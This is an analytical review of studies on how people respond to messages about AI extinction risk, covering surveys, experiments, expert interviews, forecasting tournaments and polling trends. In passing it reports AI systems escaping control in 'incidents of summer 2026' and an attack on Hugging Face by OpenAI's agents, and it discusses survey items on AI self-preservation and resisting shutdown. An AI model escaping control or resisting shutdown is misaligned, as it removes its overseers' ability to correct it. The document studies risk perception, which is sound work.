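A master's student at Oxford who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum as Johanna divided 1,200 Americans into four groups for her dissertation. One group was a control, and the other three each read a different version of an article saying that advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One version focused only on the dangers, another described promising efforts to reduce them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

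The frightening article raised people's ratings of the risk the most. Among those who read it, 9% gave existential risk from AI the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most, even though readers found it less credible than the hopeful article.

All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. The hopeful one had the highest average, but the differences between the three were small enough to be due to chance. Johanna thinks hope may have helped because it persuaded readers that regulation would work.

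Readers of the frightening and hopeful articles were also slightly more likely than the control group to say they would look for more information or start a conversation about AI risk within six months, but nobody checked whether they did.

Johanna asks readers to treat the results with caution. This was her first study of this kind, she had one summer to write it up, and she says she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. A commenter pointed out that the study used only one article for each emotion, so some other feature of the articles might explain the differences. Her claim that fear itself caused the results is weaker still, because she could randomise which article people read but not how afraid they felt. People already worried about AI would probably have felt more fear whichever article they read.

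### Whether extinction crowds out other harms

Critics say that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions, lost jobs and disinformation. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this claim in three experiments on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

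Three groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, about either the existential risks, the immediate harms or the benefits of AI. A control group saw none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how much they would matter.

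The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These effects are small, but they came from five headlines. In every group of the third experiment, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests they ran, this difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact 0.11 points higher, which could easily be chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, and Gilardi said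 in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'".

Some people who worry about extinction draw a stronger conclusion from these experiments with headlines. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats them as proof that the charge of distraction is false. The experiments do count against one version of the charge, in which a reader who starts to worry about extinction stops worrying about bias. But people can rate every risk highly on a scale, while a regulator with ten staff or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between risks. A review of research on how people see AI, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), accepts the result for individuals but says it leaves open the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

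### Ten arguments and one about music

People can also be more or less open to particular arguments. Katja Grace's *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, posted by AI Impacts in September 2024, describes four small polls that she ran with Nathan Young, covering about 570 Americans in all. Grace and Young asked each person how likely very advanced AI was to make humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, showed them one of eleven short arguments, and asked again.

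Grace and Young included a decoy argument. They introduced it as a reason to think that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute a lot to the production of music. The decoy was less effective than most of the real arguments at raising people's estimates, but more effective than two of the ten. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument. Perhaps many of them had not read it closely, or gave a middling score to anything presented as an argument.

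In the main poll of 500 people, the real arguments raised the average estimate by only about 1.3 points. Across the whole poll, 20% of participants raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. A before-and-after test like this can contain a lot of random movement, and some people's estimates changed only because they had forgotten where they had left a slider.

The most effective arguments were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example because AI speeds everything up or gives people catastrophic tools. Arguments about AI systems as a rival species or as competent agents with bad goals were less effective. The least effective argument was that experts are worried, which campaigners often use in public. A commenter suggested that participants may have found this argument reassuring, because it mentioned that experts give extinction a probability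 of around 5%, while the average participant's initial estimate was 24%.

In the first poll, Grace and Young had listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while only seven raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose overall. Soares's audience at Harvard also heard objections and still moved up, but Soares was there to answer them. Most of the other tests gave people only one side of the case, which seldom happens outside an experiment.

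Grace calls the polls "small and scrappy" and did not check them carefully for errors. Only about 45 people saw each argument in the main poll, so repeating the poll could easily change the ranking.

### The case for talking about jobs and children

Some campaigners have concluded that talking to the public about extinction does not work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) points out that three years of prominent warnings have not produced a mass movement. People rarely searched the web for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 statement by AI scientists. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had confided in a chatbot.

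They give three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate anything that grows exponentially, and find it hard to care about dangers unlike anything in their own lives. A parent, for example, can imagine losing a child much more easily than she can imagine a superintelligence.

To test this, the team wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person chose the most and least compelling of four messages, and did this 15 times. The team wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall, although 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth.

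Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public to demand limits on AI. Their two co-authors are from the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. All four take existential risk seriously. In a footnote, they say early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act, and they suggest that people in AI safety are unusual in being able to respond to such messages. They therefore have no reason to want extinction messages to fail, but they do need a strategy to offer, and the paper reads as an argument for one.

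The survey supports a narrower claim than the team makes. Asking people to choose between messages shows which one they prefer, not whether any of them changes their beliefs or leads them to act, so the ranking may not reflect how persuasive each message is. The team's own focus groups also cast doubt on the winning theme, because participants who feared for their jobs rarely saw this as a political matter and thought it was up to them to retrain.

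The absence of a mass movement also does not show that extinction was the wrong subject, because warnings about AI and jobs had been in the news for just as long and had not produced one by 2025 either. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, moved the American public, and few films have made more viewers think about their own deaths. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people in 1983 knew about Hiroshima and many remembered bombed cities, so nuclear war was not abstract to them.

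If that is right, extinction messages should work better once people have seen real AI systems escape control. The team ran its survey before the incidents of summer 2026. The Existential Risk Observatory thinks that those incidents and faster progress in AI may have helped raise awareness of existential risk this year. It also reports that, in its earlier studies, people who knew about the risk often supported measures as strong as a compulsory pause. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, 52% of participants became moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence. Johanna's frightening article also raised support for a pause more than her hopeful one did.

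The two sides partly want different things. A campaigner who needs voters to support a law may not care whether they do so for their children's sake or to prevent extinction. But someone who joins out of concern about children using chatbots may be satisfied when companies set age limits, and would have no particular reason to demand limits on training more powerful systems. The success of a message about jobs is irrelevant to anyone who wants more people to prioritise existential risk itself.

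### Lasting belief, ranking and action

The tests vary a good deal in design, but all of them stop early.

| Test | People | Compared with | Closest it came to action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory, both tests | 850 | Their own earlier answers | Stated likelihood of voting in a referendum on a pause |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Their own earlier answers | Agreeing that the risk should be a global priority |
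| Hou and colleagues, readers of warnings | 97 | Their own earlier answers | Nothing |
| Johanna | 1,200 | A control group | Saying they would read or talk about the risk |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | A control group | A petition, with no result in the article |
| AI Impacts | about 570 | Their own earlier answers, and a decoy argument | Nothing |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Other messages | Choosing the message most likely to make them act |

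None of these researchers followed up with the participants weeks later, so nobody knows how much of any effect lasted. Prolific lets researchers invite the same people again, so cost is probably not the obstacle.

These studies also showed little about how people rank AI risk against other problems. Kestin and Soares asked whether it should be a priority "alongside" pandemics and nuclear war, but a person can agree to that about many problems at once. The Observatory's participants ranked possible causes of extinction, but someone can think AI is the most likely cause and still prefer to fund cancer research. Researchers could learn more by asking each participant to divide $100 between charities working on AI risk, malaria, climate change and other problems, then paying out the choices of a few participants picked at random.

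Action is the hardest outcome to record, but researchers studying other political issues have used petitions to do it. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot about an issue and could then sign a real petition in a window within the survey. Signers' names and email addresses went to the petition's website, and the researchers did not keep them. Publicly signing a petition takes more commitment than ticking a box, though far less than changing jobs.

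Hoes and Gilardi included a petition for responsible AI development in their first experiment, so the same method could work for AI risk with a large enough sample. If 5% of people signed without a warning and 7% signed after reading one, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The total of about 4,400 is smaller than the number Hoes and Gilardi recruited for their third experiment.

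## Interviews and debates with experts

Most tests on the public gave people a few minutes with a message. Experts have spent far longer discussing the arguments, in interviews of up to an hour and in paid debates that ran for weeks or months. Many of them also knew enough about AI to challenge the arguments.

### Ninety-seven interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, who studies how AI researchers respond to the case for worrying about AI, interviewed 97 of them. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences in 2021, and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* reports that Gates recruited interviewees by unsolicited email and paid them for a video call of 40 to 60 minutes. The payment matters because people who think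 the subject is silly will seldom discuss it for an hour unpaid.

*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) states the two arguments central to the interviews. The first is that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second is that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them.

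The researchers were divided on both arguments. Those who rejected the first often said that engineers would solve the problem in the normal course of building AI, or would catch faults in testing before release. Others said that people also have conflicting aims and society copes, or that alignment need not be perfect. The usual replies to the second argument were that nobody would give a system an objective with that result, and that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen interviewees said that misuse of AI was a bigger worry, and 11 thought that other large risks to humanity were worse.

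Few of the experts who raise these objections deny that a powerful system with the wrong goals would be dangerous. They mostly predict that competent people will notice the problem and fix it, which is a claim about companies and governments as much as about machines. Expertise in machine learning gives them only limited authority on how companies and governments will behave.

Three-quarters of the interviewees said at some point in the interview that humanity would eventually build AI with very general abilities, but only about a third of these expected it within 50 years. Another 22% thought it would never happen, usually because they could not see how current progress would lead to it. Gates concludes that expecting such AI is more or less a prerequisite for worrying about it. ChatGPT was released later that year, so some of the people who doubted in March that such AI would be built may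 have answered differently by the end of the year.

### Half a year later

Five or six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had caused them to do something new in their work.

This is the longest follow-up of any test described so far, and half is a surprisingly high share for one conversation with a stranger (it surprised Gates too). But the researchers were not asked which way their beliefs had moved. One who came away thinking that safety advocates could not answer his main objection could truthfully have said yes. There was also no comparison group of similar researchers who had not been interviewed. The person asking had also spent an hour taking an interest in their opinions, which may have made them more inclined to say yes.

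The 15% comes to about 12 people. None of them had said in the interview that they would be interested in working on alignment, which Gates calls strange. Gates did not ask everyone about this and tended to skip the question with people who rejected the arguments, so the pattern may partly reflect who was asked. Of the 55 who answered, 13 were potentially interested. Nearly all of these wanted to know more first, or wanted a specific research question or some incentive. The others tended to say it was not their problem, they lacked the right skills, or they would need to see examples of the danger in current systems.

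Gates had trouble predicting who would be affected. Neither a person's expected date for advanced AI nor their opinion of the two arguments helped. The one useful sign was whether they said at the end of the call that they had changed their mind about anything, as 24 of 58 did. (Gates was less likely to ask people who seemed frustrated, so that share is too high.)

Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities, and those who rejected them had published less influential work on average. If the pattern is real, it counts against the idea that worry about AI is mainly found on the fringe of the field. But it may be due to chance, because Gates looked through dozens of graphs and did not correct for the number of comparisons.

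### What machine-learning researchers like to read

*What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (Gates and Burns, 2022) reports a small test of introductory readings. Twenty-eight researchers, chosen at random from authors at three machine-learning conferences, rated how much they liked each reading, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The researchers liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, best. Gates's talk about the interviews and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher, came next, followed by pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell. The researchers tended not to like an essay by Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and they liked Carlsmith's work on power-seeking AI least. People in effective altruism admire both, and so do Gates and Burns. In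 their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for authors who work on AI, and complained of speculation, philosophy and too much emphasis on fear.

Steinhardt describes this difference in taste as one between engineering and philosophical approaches to AI safety. People who take the engineering approach start from faults in existing systems and ask which will get worse, while those who take the philosophical approach reason about very advanced systems and accept thought experiments about scenarios that no current system could carry out. Carlsmith's six-step argument is philosophical in this sense, and a reader who distrusts that approach may give up before deciding whether any particular step is wrong.

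The ratings do not show which reading changed anyone's mind. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because there was little to dispute. As one commenter pointed out, an article that was not about AI risk could have received the highest ratings. Another suggested swapping the authors' names to see whether Cotra's essay would do better under the name of someone conference-goers respect. That experiment would be easy to run and informative, but it would require temporarily misleading the participants.

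Commenters also disagreed about what to do with such results. One thought that gentle introductions might get researchers thinking about related problems, so that a year later they would be more receptive to the argument about extinction or would reach it themselves. Another was alarmed, because choosing arguments by how well people receive them works just as well for false conclusions as for true ones. The first commenter replied that they would never say anything untrue and would be happy for sceptics to use the same approach on them. This is a reasonable defence, but a researcher who reads only the gentle version may end up working on a problem that has little to do with existential risk.

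### The least familiar were the least worried

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines how experts who worry about existential risk from AI differ from those who don't. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of that risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and 111 (about 10%) took part. Two-thirds of the participants were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship that Field was also part of.

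Participants rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5. These are five of them:

| Statement | Share who agreed | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
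| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Field treats the 77% as a consensus, but 43% thought the same risks were overstated, so at least a fifth of the sample must have agreed with both statements. The two are compatible, because a researcher can think that colleagues should worry a little about the risks and that newspapers greatly exaggerate them.

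Field also asked how well participants knew certain terms. For "instrumental convergence", the idea that goals such as staying switched on are useful for almost any other goal, 63% had at most heard of the term, and only 21% knew it well or fairly well. The abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it. The more familiar people were with the term, the less they agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated. The differences were even clearer for "scalable oversight", which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of those who knew this term, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

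Field suggests that scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with it. The evidence for this is thin. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated is −0.23, so variation in one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. A good part of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the terms and were very worried. There were very few of them, probably seven, since every average in their column is a multiple of one-seventh.

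Knowing the vocabulary is also different from knowing the argument. Half the sample expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, although most of them did not know the term for it. Another item on Field's list, "coherent extrapolated volition", is Yudkowsky's phrase for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. Someone who recognises it has probably spent time on LessWrong, where people tend to be worried about AI for several reasons besides having learned the terms.

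Other data show a similar pattern. In Gates's interviews, people who had already heard of AI safety or alignment were a little more likely to accept the arguments. A large 2022 survey by AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much they had thought about machines that outperform humans, and *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that those who had thought about them more believed more in existential risk. So the correlation is probably real. It could arise because learning the arguments persuades people, or because people who find them plausible keep reading while others stop.

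Field's survey contains a small experiment that bears on the first explanation. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, by Russell, Aschenbrenner and the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article about AI misuse. Agreement with the statements barely changed, and Field could not distinguish the changes from chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, so about 22 read each passage, and the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Several participants disliked what they read. One objected that Aschenbrenner had extended a line through some data points, and that anyone who could predict the future like that would be rich from the stock market.

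### Trammell's filter

The economist Philip Trammell has explained how the second possibility could mislead a whole community. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the main part of his argument. People hear an unusual claim, such as that AI safety is the best use of charitable money, and listen to a first round of arguments. How convincing the arguments seem depends partly on how good they are and partly on luck. People who are unimpressed leave, while the rest ask further questions and hear a second round, after which some of them leave too. After several rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well believe the claim, because only people who were impressed by the earlier arguments heard the later ones.

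An invented example shows how strong the effect can be even if nobody changes their mind. A thousand people hear the claim that AI may destroy humanity, and 200 of them agree and 800 disagree. At each stage, 80% of those who agree continue to the next, but only 40% of those who disagree do.

| Stage reached | Agree | Disagree | Share who agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hear the claim | 200 | 800 | 20% |
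| Read an article | 160 | 320 | 33% |
| Read a book | 128 | 128 | 50% |
| Take a course | 102 | 51 | 67% |
| Follow the technical debate | 82 | 20 | 80% |

A survey of these people would find, as Field did, that those who know the subject best are the most worried. But in this example the article, the book and the course persuaded no one, so the finding would not show that knowledge produced the worry.

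Trammell adds that when an argument has many steps, its believers can answer every critic to the satisfaction of most listeners, even though most listeners reject the conclusion. Suppose that a case has five steps, that 80% of people accept each one, and that accepting one step makes nobody more likely to accept another. Only 33% of people then accept all five (0.8^5), but whichever step a sceptic rejects, 80% of people think she is wrong about it.

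This filter makes agreement among the well-informed weaker evidence than it looks. It doesn't show that people worried about AI are mistaken, because it would operate even if they were right, and it also operates on flat-earthers and Sikhs. Believers go through a separate filter, since many of them stop reading critics after seeing a few bad objections.

A commenter called Raemon gave Noosphere89 one answer to this. He was unsure about AI risk at first because he could imagine clever people talking him into something false. Over about four years he read the critics' replies, and they hardly seemed to understand the main points, which persuaded him to take the risk seriously. Reading what the other side wrote is better than counting who believes what. But Trammell's filter predicts that a believer will find most objections unconvincing, so Raemon's experience is about what we would expect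 whether or not the arguments for AI risk are sound.

Some people got through all the stages and still disagree. In 2019 AI Impacts talked to four researchers who thought AI safety would probably be solved without extra help from people concerned with the long-term future. The Alignment Newsletter, whose writer was one of the four, reports that they were relatively unconvinced by the traditional arguments for AI risk and thought sudden jumps in AI's abilities fairly unlikely. In the invented table they would be among the 20 in the last row. Their reasons deserve more attention than their number suggests, because they had already heard the replies to objections.

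The obvious remedy is to stop people from dropping out. Trammell expects that most people would stay unconvinced if they were chosen at random and made to sit through every round. His example is a hypothetical claim, but researchers could test the prediction for AI by paying sceptics to stay.

### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to make better predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting events a few months or years ahead. The other 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general.

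Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group of either superforecasters or experts, and then joined teams that mixed the two. Finally, teams read one another's reasoning. The institute could not reward a correct forecast of extinction after the event, so it needed other incentives. For distant questions, it rewarded people for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. It also rewarded good explanations, persuasiveness and willingness to update.

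Months of discussion between superforecasters and experts did not bring their estimates much closer. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. For extinction from any cause, the figures were about 1% and 6%.

Some participants did not discuss much. One has since written that they answered the first set of questions, never talked to their teammates and skipped the rest. Selection also matters, since many of the AI experts probably chose their subject because it worried them. A good record of predicting elections a year ahead is only modest evidence of skill at predicting the next 78 years.

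### Eleven against eleven

In the spring of 2023 the institute ran a smaller and more intensive project with 22 people. Eleven were experts in AI or related fields who were worried about AI, and the other 11 were sceptics, most of them superforecasters. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for the questions their disagreement depended on. The institute published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*.

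| Median estimate | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.10% |
| The same, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

After eight weeks, the concerned group's estimate was still more than 150 times the sceptics'. Each side could describe the other's position well by the end, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap. Both sides also thought AI would probably become very powerful this century.

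The last row of the table is more surprising than the first two, because the sceptics put the risk this century at about one in a thousand but thought AI had a nearly one-in-three chance of doing terrible harm eventually. The two questions are not strictly comparable, since the last row counts a huge fall in population or life satisfaction as well as extinction. Still, many of the sceptics evidently expected dangerous changes to come slowly, with time for people to respond. They also thought that killing everyone would be very hard, and that anyone predicting something unprecedented ought to have very good evidence. The concerned group thought that building something more capable than humanity was dangerous in itself, so whoever said it would be safe had to provide the evidence.

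Arguments about AI do not easily settle which side bears the burden of proof. People who start from the rarity of world-ending catastrophes will treat each step of Carlsmith's argument as a chance for things to go right, while those who start from what happened to other apes when humans arrived will see the same steps as details.

### Waiting for evidence

The 22 participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best candidates was independent testers finding that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that learning whether this had happened would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 20.

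A low estimate makes a small average change almost inevitable, even if some events would matter a great deal. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.12% and would raise it to 10% if he saw a certain event. To be consistent, he must give that event at most a 1.2% chance of happening, because 1.2% of 10% is already 0.12%. The event adds little to the average because he is nearly sure he will never see it, but if it does happen, he should change his mind substantially.

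Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. The superforecasters put the chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 at 2.3%, and the experts put it at 8.6%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also underestimated how quickly AI would improve on several standard tests, the superforecasters by more. But across all the questions that could be checked by 2025, many of them unrelated to AI, the institute found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Participants who forecast well were neither more nor less worried about extinction than those who forecast badly.

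So the experts were less wrong about the speed of AI progress, and this should count somewhat against sceptics whose main reason was that powerful AI was a long way off. It counts much less against sceptics who expected powerful AI this century and thought people would manage it, because winning a medal in mathematics doesn't show that an AI would resist being switched off.

The stalemate does not show that the arguments for AI risk are weak. The concerned group's median fell only from 25% to 20% over eight weeks with good critics, and it might have fallen much further if the arguments were weak. The arguments do not seem overwhelming either, since the sceptics' median rose by only 0.02 percentage points. Each group kept its own view of how the world usually goes, which it had formed long before the project and which probably determined who was invited to which side.

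People without such settled views seem easier to persuade. Most of Gates's interviewees had heard of AI safety but fewer than half had heard of alignment, and half of the interviewees reported a lasting effect from a one-hour interview. At Harvard, too, the self-described experts changed their views least. But Gates asked only whether beliefs had changed, while the institute asked for a number. A sceptic who went from 0.10% to 0.12% might also have answered yes to Gates's question.

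Hinton and Bengio had already formed their views, and they changed them mostly because of how AI systems performed. The institute could learn whether their case is typical by asking the same 22 people its questions again. Much has happened since the spring of 2023, including the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and the participants wrote down beforehand which kinds of events should change their minds.

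## Public opinion over time

Tracking changes in public opinion requires asking the same question repeatedly, but Our World in Data notes that most surveys of attitudes to AI cover a single moment. One exception comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, the campaign group that tested news articles and videos on the public.

### Naming AI without a prompt

The Observatory recruits about 300 American adults through Prolific and asks them to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, most probable first. The question doesn't mention AI, so people have to think of it themselves. The Observatory counts anyone who lists AI, in any position, as aware of AI existential risk. It also accepts "robots" and "computers", but not "technology".

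The shares below come from the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. The intervals assume 300 people in each survey.

| Survey | Named AI | Rise since the last survey | 95% interval for the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | | |
| April 2023 | 12% | 5 points | 0 to 10 |
| April 2024 | 15% | 3 points | −2 to 8 |
| December 2025 | 24% | 9 points | 3 to 15 |
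| Summer 2026 | 34% | 10 points | 3 to 17 |

"Aware" only loosely describes what the Observatory measures. It counts someone who writes "robots" after watching a *Terminator* film as aware, and a philosopher who has studied the argument for years and rejects it as unaware. The Observatory calls its method rough and says that some participants do not take the questions seriously. It does not consider the 34% very meaningful by itself and has more trust in the direction of the trend.

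### How much could be chance

Between the last two surveys, each of 300 people, the share rose by 10 points, from 24% to 34%. Chance is unlikely to explain all of this, but the true rise could have been small, and was probably somewhere between 3 and 17 points. If a share p of a random sample of n people gives some answer, the variance of that share is p(1 − p)/n. The variance of the difference between two samples' shares is the sum of their variances, which here is 0.24 × 0.76/300 + 0.34 × 0.66/300, or about 0.00136. Its square root gives a standard error of 3.7 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 7 points, in each direction.

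The Observatory also suggests, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster, though the data are also consistent with a steady rise since 2024. The share rose by 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025 (0.45 points a month) and by 10 points in roughly the next eight months (1.25 a month). Both rates depend on the December figure of 24%. If the true share that month was 27%, which is well within the margin of error, the rates would be 0.6 and about 0.9.

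These intervals account only for random sampling error, and Prolific's users are not a random sample of the American public. A bias that affected every survey equally would matter little for the trend, but the Observatory's earlier samples leaned towards the Democrats, and it is liberals whose views have changed. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. These changes would have raised overall concern by 9 points in a group with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, but by 14 points in a group with three liberals for every conservative. The Observatory's series may therefore exaggerate how much concern has risen in the country as a whole.

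### The same question in Britain

Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 British adults in the summer of 2024 and weighted the answers to match the population by age, education, vote and other characteristics. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and staff checked the results. An estimated 9% of British adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 37% for pandemics and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events.

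The Observatory had found 15% in America a few months earlier. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Americans may have been more worried, or the Observatory's sample may have included too many people who follow AI.

Polls that offer a list support the second explanation. When YouGov let Britons choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list in 2023, about 17% chose AI, nearly twice the share that named it unprompted in Rethink Priorities' survey. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may not think of AI until someone mentions it, or may think of it but worry about looking silly. In America, by contrast, only 16% of the 1,128 people YouGov (2025) polled in August 2025 chose AI from a similar list, while 24% of the Observatory's participants named it unprompted four months later. Unless American opinion changed a great deal in those four months, the Observatory's percentages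 are probably too high for the country as a whole.

### Agreeing that the risk matters

Support is much higher when the question mentions the danger. On 2 and 3 June 2023, days after AI scientists published their one-sentence statement on extinction, Rethink Priorities asked 2,407 Americans about it. Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction*, estimated that a majority in every age group would support the statement. They warn that people who support it may not support policies that would make AI a priority comparable to pandemics or nuclear weapons.

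How many Americans say they worry that AI threatens humanity depends heavily on the question's wording, as three polls from September and October 2026 show. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% are very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll for Politico in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, including 17% who thought this almost certain. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that 33% saw a high risk of human extinction in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos.

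These results are consistent with one another. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 2% can reasonably be "somewhat concerned" about it, and might call the risk moderate but probably wouldn't call it high. She might also leave AI off a list of three causes because she thinks nuclear war, a pandemic and climate change are all more likely. None of the three figures measures how many people put AI first.

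Some concern about human survival is about people misusing AI rather than losing control of it. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

### Where AI ranks

The closest these polls come to making people choose is YouGov's list of causes of extinction. In August 2025 AI came fifth among Americans:

| Cause (up to three choices) | Share choosing it |
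|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% |
| Climate change | 34% |
| A pandemic | 26% |
| A meteor or asteroid | 22% |
| Robots or AI | 16% |
| A volcano or tsunami | 15% |
| A religious apocalypse | 12% |

Limiting people to three choices can hide concern about AI. Only 12% of Democrats chose AI, compared with 18% of Republicans, but 56% of Democrats had used one of their choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. Rethink Priorities found something similar in Britain, where voters for the right-wing party Reform UK tended to be the most likely to name AI, and suggests that this was because fewer of them had listed climate change. The same limit affects the Observatory's series. If people stopped thinking about pandemics as Covid receded, more of them could have chosen AI without being more afraid of it.

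Extinction ranked last among the dangers of AI itself that ABC and its partners reported. Far more people saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems (73%), eliminating many jobs (65%), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62%) and increasing economic inequality (54%). When Trippenbach and colleagues tested campaign messages a year earlier, people similarly preferred messages about jobs to messages about extinction. The ABC figures don't show that people consider extinction less important, because the question was about how likely each outcome was.

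Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports on a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About 8 in 10 Americans said the government should treat keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents could give both the top rating. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota who took part, said people relate to *The Terminator*, but his main concern is that self-driving trucks will take his job.

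None of these questions involved comparing AI with the cost of living, healthcare or crime. High concern in a poll about AI is therefore weak evidence of how voters or donors would rank it among all the problems they face.

### Four events and a rising line

The Observatory has no survey from before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but YouGov's British series goes back further. In 2016 only 5% of Britons chose AI as a likely cause of extinction, and YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) describes a sudden rise after six years of tracking. YouGov mentions both ChatGPT and the extinction statement of May 2023 as background, but its series cannot show how much either contributed.

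The Observatory ran surveys in April 2023, before that statement, and in April 2024, after it. Awareness rose by 3 points between the two, which was the smallest rise in the series and could easily be due to chance. If the statement had a large effect on what Americans thought of unprompted, most of that effect had disappeared within a year.

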